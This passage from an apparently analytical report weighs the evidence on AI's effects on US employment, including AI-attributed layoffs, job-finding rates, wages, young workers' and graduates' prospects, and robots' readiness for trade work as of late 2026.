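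The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a small effect on jobs, but say they would notice widespread disruption. Martha Gimbel, one of the researchers, has called AI's effect on jobs a "lightning strike" as opposed to a house fire, according to Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025). She means that AI is hitting particular groups of workers very hard, whereas Musk uses lightning to describe how quickly AI will affect all digital work.

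### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the layoffs that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers attributed 20,992 job cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times as many as in October. From January to November they attributed 142,393 cuts to it, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported the firm's figures in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%.

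The share rose so steeply partly because other layoffs fell. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). More than half of the fall was in government, which had made very heavy job cuts in 2025, when Musk was helping to reduce federal spending.

One company probably caused much of November's jump. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, announced that by 2030 it would cut 20 to 30% of the staff who make and supply its products. Consumer products companies led all industries that month with 16,807 cuts, and Ohio led all states with 15,790. If Challenger counted the plan under AI, as seems likely, much of the increase comes from cuts that are years away and mostly affect physical work rather than desk jobs.

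The insurance figures are closer to Musk's subject, since insurance companies employ mainly office workers. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, the most Challenger has recorded for the industry in a month and slightly more than in November 2008, during the financial crisis. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that insurers and consumer goods makers had joined technology companies in citing AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

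A company's stated reason for cutting jobs may not be the real one. Investors would rather hear that a firm is becoming more efficient than that its sales are falling or that it hired too many people in 2021, so executives have a motive to blame AI. Critics call this "AI washing". Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, say an employer's plan has to name the work that AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). An insurer would meet that standard by identifying a category of claims its staff no longer process, but not by merely mentioning efficiency.

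Employers can also leave AI out of their stated reasons for job cuts when it played a part. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs between October 2025 and early 2026, during a major push into AI, but said it was doing so to reduce bureaucracy, according to Briefly, a site that summarises news stories. Firms also make no announcement when they leave a vacancy unfilled.

Workers report far more job losses from AI than employers do. In the summer of 2026, YouGov polled 1,250 American workers, and about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said AI had helped them get promoted, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Given the sample size, the true share who lost jobs is probably between 2% and 4%. In a workforce of about 170 million, 3% is roughly 5 million people, more than twenty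 times the 214,218 job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since Challenger began tracking them in 2023.

Neither number is close to a proper count, because employers announce only some of their layoffs and workers often can't know why they were dismissed. But even 5 million job losses over three and a half years would be less than 1% of the workforce a year. The employers' total for 2026 is far smaller, about the number of new unemployment claims Americans file in a single week.

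### Fewer hires instead of more layoffs

A firm that wants fewer bookkeepers can wait for some of them to leave. If a fifth of them quit or retire each year and the firm replaces only half of those, the department shrinks by 10% a year and halves in less than seven years without any layoffs. Layoff counts don't include the people who would otherwise have been hired.

Unemployment can rise across an economy when unemployed people take longer to find work, even if workers lose or leave their jobs no faster than before. In a stable labour market, the unemployment rate is about *s*/(*s* + *f*), where *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. If *s* is 1.5% and *f* is 30%, unemployment is 4.8%. If *f* then falls to 25% while *s* stays the same, unemployment rises to 5.7%.

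*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in the occupations whose tasks AI is better at. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving or losing their jobs at a faster rate.

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* that the chances of finding work had fallen more for people in occupations highly exposed to AI. The largest fall was among those who also had a stable employment history. But that group is too small to account for the national decline by itself, and less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023. In their follow-up, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they called AI exposure "an important but not dominant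 factor".

These findings are hard to reconcile with Yale's, which show no link between AI and unemployment. They may differ partly because the lab's latest analysis uses measures of how much people use AI, while Kaymak's measure is based on exposure, meaning what AI can do. If an employer stopped hiring copywriters because it expected AI to write its advertisements next year, exposure would predict unemployment better than current use does. The result also depends on which workers are counted. The Dallas Fed found that employment had fallen with exposure only among younger workers, with a slight effect on the overall unemployment rate.

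A Brookings review considers all of this research too preliminary to settle anything, and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive of the evidence on job finding, which two regional Federal Reserve banks found separately, though neither could show that AI was the cause. Many of the occupations exposed to AI are in technology and finance, which also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates.

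### Pay and hiring where people use AI

Exposure is a judgement about what AI could do, so a study of how people actually use it should be more informative. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, divides 321 occupations into those with high and low AI use, based on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. It then compares how pay and employment changed in each group between 2015 and 2025. If pay rose by 10% in one group and 4% in the other after ChatGPT came out, the study would attribute the six-point difference to AI. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if pay in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI.

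Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" in occupations with high AI use. They seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been without AI, because they put the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. Read literally, the phrase could also mean that growth slowed from, for example, 2% a year to 1.87%, but the loss would then be much smaller.

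The details make AI a less convincing cause. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners had no significant loss. A fall of about a quarter in any group's pay within three years would be extraordinary. Low-paid workers also got unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022. The slowdown after those raises ended could look like an effect of AI in any low-paid occupation that used it.

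The pay data may be a problem too. Figures for individual American occupations usually come from a government survey called OEWS. It pools three years of responses, so a sudden change in pay shows up only gradually. In the same September newsletter, Berger discussed how to use this survey properly in research on AI and wages. The usage records are also biased because they cover only one company's AI. Edlich and Slok cite research showing that chat logs overrepresent general tasks such as editing and programming, and they think this makes their estimate too low.

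If the pay result holds up despite these doubts, it would fit Restrepo's model, in which the cost of computing limits what people can earn, better than it fits Musk's view or the ILO's. Musk and the ILO disagree about whether jobs disappear, but pay could fall even if employers kept all their bookkeepers.

Denmark provides a more precise test because its official records cover everyone's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to those records. They found no significant effect on pay or hours by 2024 and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, which helps explain why so little changed. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, cite the Danish work among studies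 that found small effects. The Danish study is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could draft an email but could not carry out a long task in a company's accounting software.

Job advertisements should react sooner than pay or employment, but studies of them disagree. Fortune reported in May that the New York Fed had found little link between exposure to AI and falling numbers of advertisements. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from a company that sells workforce data, shows advertisements falling in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, and employment growing more slowly. However, firms that have adopted AI increased their staff by 27% more than firms that haven't. Revelio notes that the adopters were already growing faster beforehand, so adopting AI can't account for the whole gap. Successful firms may have more money to spend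 on both new software and new staff.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, May 2026) uses the job descriptions in online advertisements to separate changes in which jobs employers offer from changes in what those jobs involve. Its sample of 9.4 million advertisements runs from January 2021 to June 2025 and covers every sector of the American economy. A language model listed the tasks in each advertisement and judged whether generative AI could do them in substantially less time at the same quality. By this measure, the average exposure of advertised jobs to generative AI rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered.

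A small example shows how they explained the fall. A company advertises 50 clerical jobs with an exposure of 0.8 and 50 care jobs with an exposure of 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Later it advertises 40 clerical jobs, now with an exposure of 0.7, and 60 care jobs, still at 0.2, so the average falls to 0.4. The shift from clerical to care jobs would have lowered the average by 0.06 if the tasks in each job had stayed the same. The change in clerical tasks would have lowered it by 0.05 if the mix of jobs had stayed the same. Together these come to 0.01 more than the actual fall, because the second figure applies the change in tasks to 50 clerical jobs when only 40 remain.

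In the real data from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the shift towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the fall. Changes in the tasks of continuing jobs accounted for 39%, and the interaction between the two for the rest. These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Employers were moving their hiring away from exposed jobs, as they would in the early stages of displacement, and changing the tasks in the jobs they kept, as the ILO expected.

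The percentages show how the fall divides up, but they don't show that AI caused it. Technology companies also had other reasons to cut hiring in 2023, and those cuts alone would reduce the number of advertisements for highly exposed jobs. Employers may also remove "drafts reports" from an advertisement even though the person they hire still drafts them.

### Output per hour and workers' share of income

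If AI were replacing office workers on a large scale, the economy would produce far more per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

That number doesn't isolate AI's effect, because output per hour also rises when firms buy better machines, when they run existing ones closer to capacity, or when low-productivity businesses close. But it does give a rough limit. If AI caused the entire increase, it cut the hours needed for the same output by about 2% in a year. If desk jobs make up a third of all hours and the whole saving came from them, that would be about 6% of desk work. The true saving could be larger only if something else was reducing productivity or if the statistics miss some output, which they may well do, since nobody measures the output of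 a legal department very accurately.

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year is on track to be the only one since 1929 in which less than half of the country's income went to workers, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labour's share differently, but its figure of 52.8% for the second quarter was also a record low.

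The model of displacement and new tasks predicts that labour's share of national income will fall if AI takes over work faster than people find new things to do. But the share began falling long before generative AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech in November that it had stayed between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

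Labour's share of income can also fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut. If workers earn half of all income, and higher profits raise total income by 0.8% while total pay stays the same, the workers' share falls to 49.6%. Companies that sell chips and build data centres have earned a lot from the AI boom, and their profits would lower labour's share even if AI replaced no clerks.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed

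The main American survey is too small to track individual occupations closely. It reaches roughly 50,000 workers each month, so it includes only about 50 people from an occupation with 0.1% of all jobs. Employment in an occupation that size would have to change by about 39% over a year before chance became an unlikely explanation. For an occupation with *n* people in the sample, the threshold as a proportion of employment is about 1.96 × √(2/*n*).

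| Occupation's share of all jobs | People in the sample | Smallest fall that would stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 39% |
| 1% | 500 | 12% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4% |

Averaging twelve months of data would shrink these thresholds by a factor of 3.5 at most, and by less in practice because the survey interviews the same households repeatedly. The thresholds also account only for chance. To attribute the fall to AI, a researcher still has to rule out interest rates, imports and everything else that affects hiring.

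For office work as a whole, the data are good enough to reject the dramatic versions of Musk's claim. Clerical jobs make up about a tenth of American employment. If half of them had disappeared since 2022 and the workers had moved to other occupations, Yale's index would have risen by about five points from that alone, and the share of workers in highly exposed jobs would have fallen sharply instead of staying level. Losing a tenth of clerical jobs would have added about one point, which is near the limit of what such a broad measure can distinguish from ordinary change. A loss of 2 or 3% could easily have happened without anyone being able to prove it.

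All of these limits apply to past effects, and much of the data behind them is out of date. The Danish figures end in 2024, the job advertisements in June 2025 and Apollo's data in 2025, before most employers could buy an AI agent that was good at office work. Companies then need time to put these agents to use. The Yale researchers list privacy, security and legal liability among the obstacles, and expect the greater risk to come when firms redesign whole processes around AI. Early signs of that appeared in 2025, when 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were for automation, while about half of ordinary chatbot use was to help a person do the work.

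In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Berger (2026) expects the overall change to take years, probably decades, and to consist of many separate transitions, some of them rapid. If so, the national figures could change little while one occupation after another collapsed. For example, if all of the roughly 339,000 US bank tellers lost their jobs next year and found different ones, Yale's index would rise by only about a fifth of a percentage point.

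## What the data show for young workers and new graduates

Employment among workers in their early twenties has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, but economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. If AI is already reducing the number of desk jobs, these workers should be affected first, because a firm can employ fewer bookkeepers by not replacing those who leave, and the people it would have hired are mostly young.

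### The payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that handles payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly records from a fixed set of these firms, which have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The three Stanford economists first published their results in August 2025 and extended the data to June 2026 in a revision that August. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models and measured how employment in each group had changed since November 2022 for workers of different ages. The household survey behind the official unemployment rate is too small for this kind of comparison.

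The data show no general displacement at these firms. Total employment rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, which is consistent with the steady mix of jobs in Yale's series. But employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. The number of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%.

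The study's headline result, drawn from these figures, is that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs.

### What a gap of 19% means

If 100 young people had exposed jobs in November 2022 and another 100 had less exposed jobs, the numbers would be 89 and 110 by June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as less exposed ones, 110 young people would have them too. The shortfall is 21, or 19% of 110. About half of it comes from the fall in exposed jobs from 100 to 89, and the rest is the missing growth from 100 to 110.

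Very different changes can produce almost the same gap:

| What happens, starting from 100 in each | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change at the ADP firms | 89 | 110 | 19% |
| Exposed jobs stay level and others grow | 100 | 123 | 19% |
| Exposed jobs fall and others stay level | 81 | 100 | 19% |
| Ten people work in shops instead of offices | 90 | 110 | 18% |

Nobody in the last row is out of work. The gap counts each of the ten people twice, because their absence lowers the number in exposed jobs and they also raise the number it is compared with.

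Something like this happened at the ADP firms. Of every 100 young workers in 2022, 57 were in exposed jobs and 43 in less exposed ones. Applying the two growth rates gives about 51 and 47 in 2026, so total employment of young workers fell by only 2%. That is still a poor result, since employment grew in every older age group, but the decline is much smaller than 19%.

The 11% fall took more than three and a half years. At that rate, it would take about 21 years for half of young people's AI-exposed jobs to disappear, compared with one to five years in Amodei's forecast for entry-level office work.

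### Fewer hires

The share of young workers who left or lost jobs exposed to AI fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. But hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones.

A cut in hiring takes years to have its full effect on the number of young workers. Suppose everybody enters an occupation at 22 and stays, so a quarter of the workers aged 22 to 25 leave the age group each year. If employers cut hiring by 21% in November 2022 and kept it there, the age group would be 14% smaller by July 2025 and 19% smaller by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a gap of 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. A single cut in hiring at the end of 2022 could therefore explain most of the widening, even if AI's effect has not grown since. But young workers actually change jobs more often than this, so their numbers should respond faster.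 In that case, a gap that keeps widening would mean that hiring was still falling.

The ILO's August 2026 report on youth employment found that AI makes it harder for young people to get a first job, according to Swissinfo. This is consistent with the ILO's forecast that AI will change jobs. If a firm uses AI to handle invoices and keeps its bookkeepers for client calls, the bookkeepers' jobs change, but the firm has no reason to hire a trainee.

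### Why the young?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the losses are so concentrated among the youngest workers because AI is good at *codified* knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at *tacit* knowledge, which comes from practice. A new bookkeeper knows the rules for recording a payment, but only an experienced one is likely to know which client always sends the same bill twice.

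Their best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, which separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 percentage points more in an occupation whose automation score was one standard deviation higher. The effect shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. A higher score for helpful uses was not associated with a fall in employment among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

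A general slowdown does not easily explain that pattern, because there is no obvious reason it would affect work that AI automates differently from work that AI helps people do. The test of codified knowledge is weaker. The researchers measured such knowledge mainly by how much formal education an occupation requires, and its link with young people's employment was no longer significant once they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation.

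Employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. Young women's employment fell more steeply than young men's, partly because more young women work in the exposed occupations that are shrinking. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations made little difference to the overall result.

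### The authors' own doubts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and say they can't tell how much of the pattern AI caused. The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Among 22 to 25-year-olds, the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When the researchers also accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the loss was 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 20 points to a gain of about 1.

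Which figure is better depends on why education matters. If pandemic schooling left graduates less prepared, employers would have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller figure is closer to AI's true effect. If AI replaces what universities teach, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Some evidence suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and rose in those least exposed.

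The pandemic also complicates the choice of starting point. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, presumably because office staff could work from home while restaurants closed. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed jobs well below their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed ones.

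Other researchers disagree about whether exposed jobs were already declining before ChatGPT. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank and colleagues argue that they were. Dominski and Lee, using data up to mid-2026, found no evidence that exposed occupations were already shedding young workers. They point out that young people in less exposed jobs, such as waiting tables, lost far more work in the pandemic. If a comparison starts from that low point, their return to work makes office jobs look as if they are declining. Dominski and Lee estimate a relative fall of about 5% for workers under 30 in exposed occupations. This is much smaller than Stanford's 19%, though it covers a wider age group and uses a different method.

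The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are representative of employers generally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual household survey, and the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. The payroll analysis also follows a fixed set of firms, which leaves out new businesses, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms that ADP's records don't cover.

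Nearly all of that discrepancy comes from education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's exposed jobs growing faster than other jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers may account for part of this. In professional, information and financial services, which employ many of the people Musk was talking about, the gap is 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. The 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy, but the evidence that young people are losing ground in typical office industries is fairly strong.

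### Interest rates

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), offer a different explanation in *Looking for the Ladder*. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, and advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Because a hiring freeze shrinks a firm's staff only gradually, one that began in the spring could have produced the fall in employment from November 2022.

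AI is also unlikely to have caused the first part of the decline, which happened too quickly. In software and customer service, almost half of the fall in young people's employment had happened by June 2023, only seven months after ChatGPT's release. Even at the end of that year, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI within six months to produce goods or services. Google sells AI and presumably doesn't want it blamed for unemployment, but that interest doesn't affect the dates.

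Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can seem to target young workers. They imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 that hires and dismisses nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them. Advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as this explanation predicts.

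The Stanford team replied in February with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), which showed that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing, but AI can do little of the work. In the August revision, accounting for this sensitivity barely changed the 18-point gap. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the available measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020, captures mainly industries that produce goods, and does not distinguish young workers from old.

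The length of the decline is a better argument against interest rates as the full explanation for the gap. Rates peaked and then fell, and a temporary hiring freeze should end when borrowing gets cheaper. To account for the whole gap, rates would have to be holding down the hiring of young office workers years later, but not the hiring of young people in other jobs.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that other causes probably explain at least part of the decline before 2024. When they compared exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm equally, the decline became significant only in 2024. AI is a much more plausible cause of a decline that starts then, because employers had had time to buy it. But these estimates are also the least stable. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young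 Workers* (2026), the team reported that the estimates had become more sensitive to choices of method after improvements to the data.

Government records give some independent evidence. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, in *You're (not) Hired* (2026), estimated that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment up to the middle of 2025. Tucker also found that when ChatGPT came out, hiring to replace people who had left dropped abruptly for young workers compared with older ones in the same industries. Neither interest rates nor AI easily explains an abrupt drop at that moment, because rates had already been rising for eight months and hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around a chatbot that was a few weeks old.

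### A bad market for all newcomers

Hiring has been slow in most of the economy, which by itself hurts people who don't yet have a job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but create few openings. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees. It concludes that AI probably isn't the cause, since young people without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

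This is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers. It doesn't explain why, among people of the same age, those in jobs exposed to AI have done so much worse. AI and other causes could both be contributing. In a Dallas Fed analysis, *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, Smith (2026) finds signs that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

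### Two studies of graduates

ADP's records show who has a job in an occupation but not what happened to people who never got one. Two studies published in September 2026 looked at new graduates directly, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper by Orr, Tucker and Warren, gives each degree subject an AI exposure score based on the occupations its graduates entered before AI chatbots became common. If 60% of a subject's graduates became programmers, with an exposure of 0.9, and 40% became teachers, with an exposure of 0.4, the subject would score 0.7. The paper then uses records of graduates' jobs and earnings to compare how people with different degrees fared at fixed times after they graduated.

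For the graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reported that many took jobs in retail and food service. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, compared their prospects, especially in computer science, with those of people graduating into a major recession.

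The 13% fall in earnings can be consistent with the Stanford study's finding that base pay hardly changed with exposure. The Stanford study measured pay within occupations, while the Census study followed graduates across occupations. If graduates in a subject used to earn $60,000 in offices, and a quarter of them now earn $30,000 in shops, their average pay falls by 12.5%, although no employer has cut anyone's salary.

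Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey to study unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no significant rise, either in the rate itself or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees.

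Official unemployment counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it misses graduates who have given up looking. Adding those who want a job but aren't searching raised the rate by nearly two points. Even by this broader measure, the summer of 2026 was not significantly worse than earlier summers.

Both results could easily be right, partly because they measure different things. A computing graduate who takes a job in a café would lower average earnings in the Census study but wouldn't raise Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate.

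The studies also differ in whom they compare. If a fifth of graduates studied the most exposed subjects and only their employment rate were 5 points lower, the rate for all graduates would be 1 point lower. A survey of this kind may not detect such a small change. With 2,000 recent graduates in each summer's data and 8% of them unemployed, a difference of up to about 1.7 points in the unemployment rate between two summers could be due to chance.

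Three of the four summers in Fairlie and Wu's comparison came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already damaged graduates' prospects in 2024 and 2025, the summer of 2026 could look normal beside them. Fairlie and Wu chose these summers because nobody agrees on when AI use at work became widespread, and the pandemic makes earlier years a poor guide.

Researchers looked for a link between unemployment in 2026 and an occupation's exposure to AI, but instead found some evidence of a link with remote work. Some economists think that working from home discourages firms from hiring juniors, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. In the Stanford data, accounting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 points to 15. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

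Fairlie and Wu's study is strong evidence against the general collapse in graduate employment that some business leaders had predicted for 2026. The Census study is more informative about whether AI harms the graduates most exposed to it, but it can't separate AI's effects from those of the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) thinks the end of the boom is still a possible rival explanation.

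### Fewer computing students

Enrolment in computer science has fallen, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Enrolment reflects students' expectations, which can be wrong. Someone who chooses a degree in 2026 will usually look for work in 2030, when AI will be very different and fewer computing graduates will be competing for jobs. In the past, students took a few years to respond to a poor job market. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Goldman Sachs thought they might now be responding faster because AI is so prominent in the news.

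Students don't seem to be avoiding AI-exposed subjects in general. The Economic Innovation Group found no such pattern, and suggests that students may see no clear signal about which subjects are safe or may expect the content of degrees to change. Computing has had the most prominent bad news, and some students may be reacting to layoffs at technology companies as much as to AI.

The fall in enrolment will eventually make the employment data harder to interpret. When the smaller classes graduate, employers will hire fewer young programmers simply because fewer apply. For the next few years, though, a fall in young people's employment in computing will still be fairly good evidence of weak demand.

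### What another year of data could settle

The Stanford team now updates its main results every month. If employers cut hiring once, at the end of 2022, and nothing has changed since, the gap should level off at around 21% by early 2027. A rise to 25% by the end of that year would mean employers had cut hiring again, long after interest rates peaked. A gap that narrowed as borrowing became cheaper would support Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument.

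A recovery in hiring would be the best test of whether AI is reducing job opportunities for young workers. In a "low-hire, low-fire" market, young people struggle to find work whether or not their occupations are highly exposed to AI, so the causes are hard to separate. If firms start hiring freely in 2027 and take on young nurses and electricians but not young analysts, the business cycle will no longer be a good explanation. The case that AI is responsible would be convincing only if the same pattern also appeared in the national surveys and outside the technology industry.

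Data on the next age group will show whether firms have stopped hiring junior staff or only delayed it. People shut out of office jobs at 23 will soon be in the group aged 26 to 30, where the gap in the main Stanford sample is about 5 points and could be due to chance. If that gap grows towards 18 points as they get older, they never got office jobs, but if it stays small, employers are hiring them a few years late.

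For graduates, researchers need the Census study's outcomes for the class of 2026, which entered the job market after AI agents became good at office work. Lower employment and earnings in exposed subjects other than computing would be strong evidence that AI was responsible, especially if those graduates applied to firms that had adopted it. Researchers can't use ADP's data to compare firms that adopted AI with those that didn't, because the firms are anonymous. They would have to link payrolls to records of each firm's AI spending, and compare firms that were growing at the same rate before they bought it.

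## Will skilled trades last longer?

Musk told Rogan that physical jobs would last "a much longer time", which suggests that young people who can't get an office job should train as electricians or plumbers instead. The ILO's researchers also think AI can do little manual work. But how long a trade provides a good living depends on robots as well as generative AI, and on how many customers and competitors a tradesperson has.

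### The ILO's scores for manual work

One of the manual tasks in the ILO's index is installing and starting up robots at new workstations. Workers in the survey gave it 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, the experts gave it 0.19, and the final score was 0.25. According to the AI model that reconciled the two scores, installation takes hands-on skill and precise calibration, but generative AI can help a little with information and instructions. For welding with various methods and machines, workers gave 0.43, while the experts' score and the final score were both 0.05.

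These low scores don't mean that machines can't do the work. Gmyrek and colleagues deliberately limited the index to generative AI, so it leaves out robots. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, yet welding scores 0.05 because a chatbot can't hold a torch. (The workers who gave it 0.43 may have been thinking of machines in general.)

Musk listed welding among the jobs that would last, although carmakers automated much of their welding long ago. A welder who mends farm machinery still has work because every break is different. The variety of the repairs seems to protect that job more than the physical nature of the work.

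### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released an AI model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind. In the most impressive recent factory result, a proof of concept from Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the production line needed them and put them in the right containers. It succeeded 96% of the time.

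The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the trial took place on working production lines in Hungary and Germany, but that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. Without those details, the 96% success rate is hard to judge. If the robot picked a bracket every 30 seconds, it would get about five wrong every hour, and someone would have to correct them.

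Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apollo's maker, Apptronik, said the model improved substantially after a few weeks of extra training and lost little of its performance on the real factory line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks is a short time for a factory that will repeat the task for years, but a plumber may start a different job every few hours.

The same model was less reliable on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and took a cup off a hook in 75%, but swept rubbish into a dustpan in only 52%. The previous version succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Screwing in a bulb means lining up the thread, which people do largely by feel. All these figures come from Google's own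 tests.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing code. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested this with a simulated humanoid that had three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then ten scored attempts in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. It could keep only its notes and code from the practice attempts.

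The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and walking to a goal, but in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks. The models did poorly at loading a dishwasher, which is more like a plumber's work than adding on an abacus is. All the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

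In earlier tests, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but did better when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

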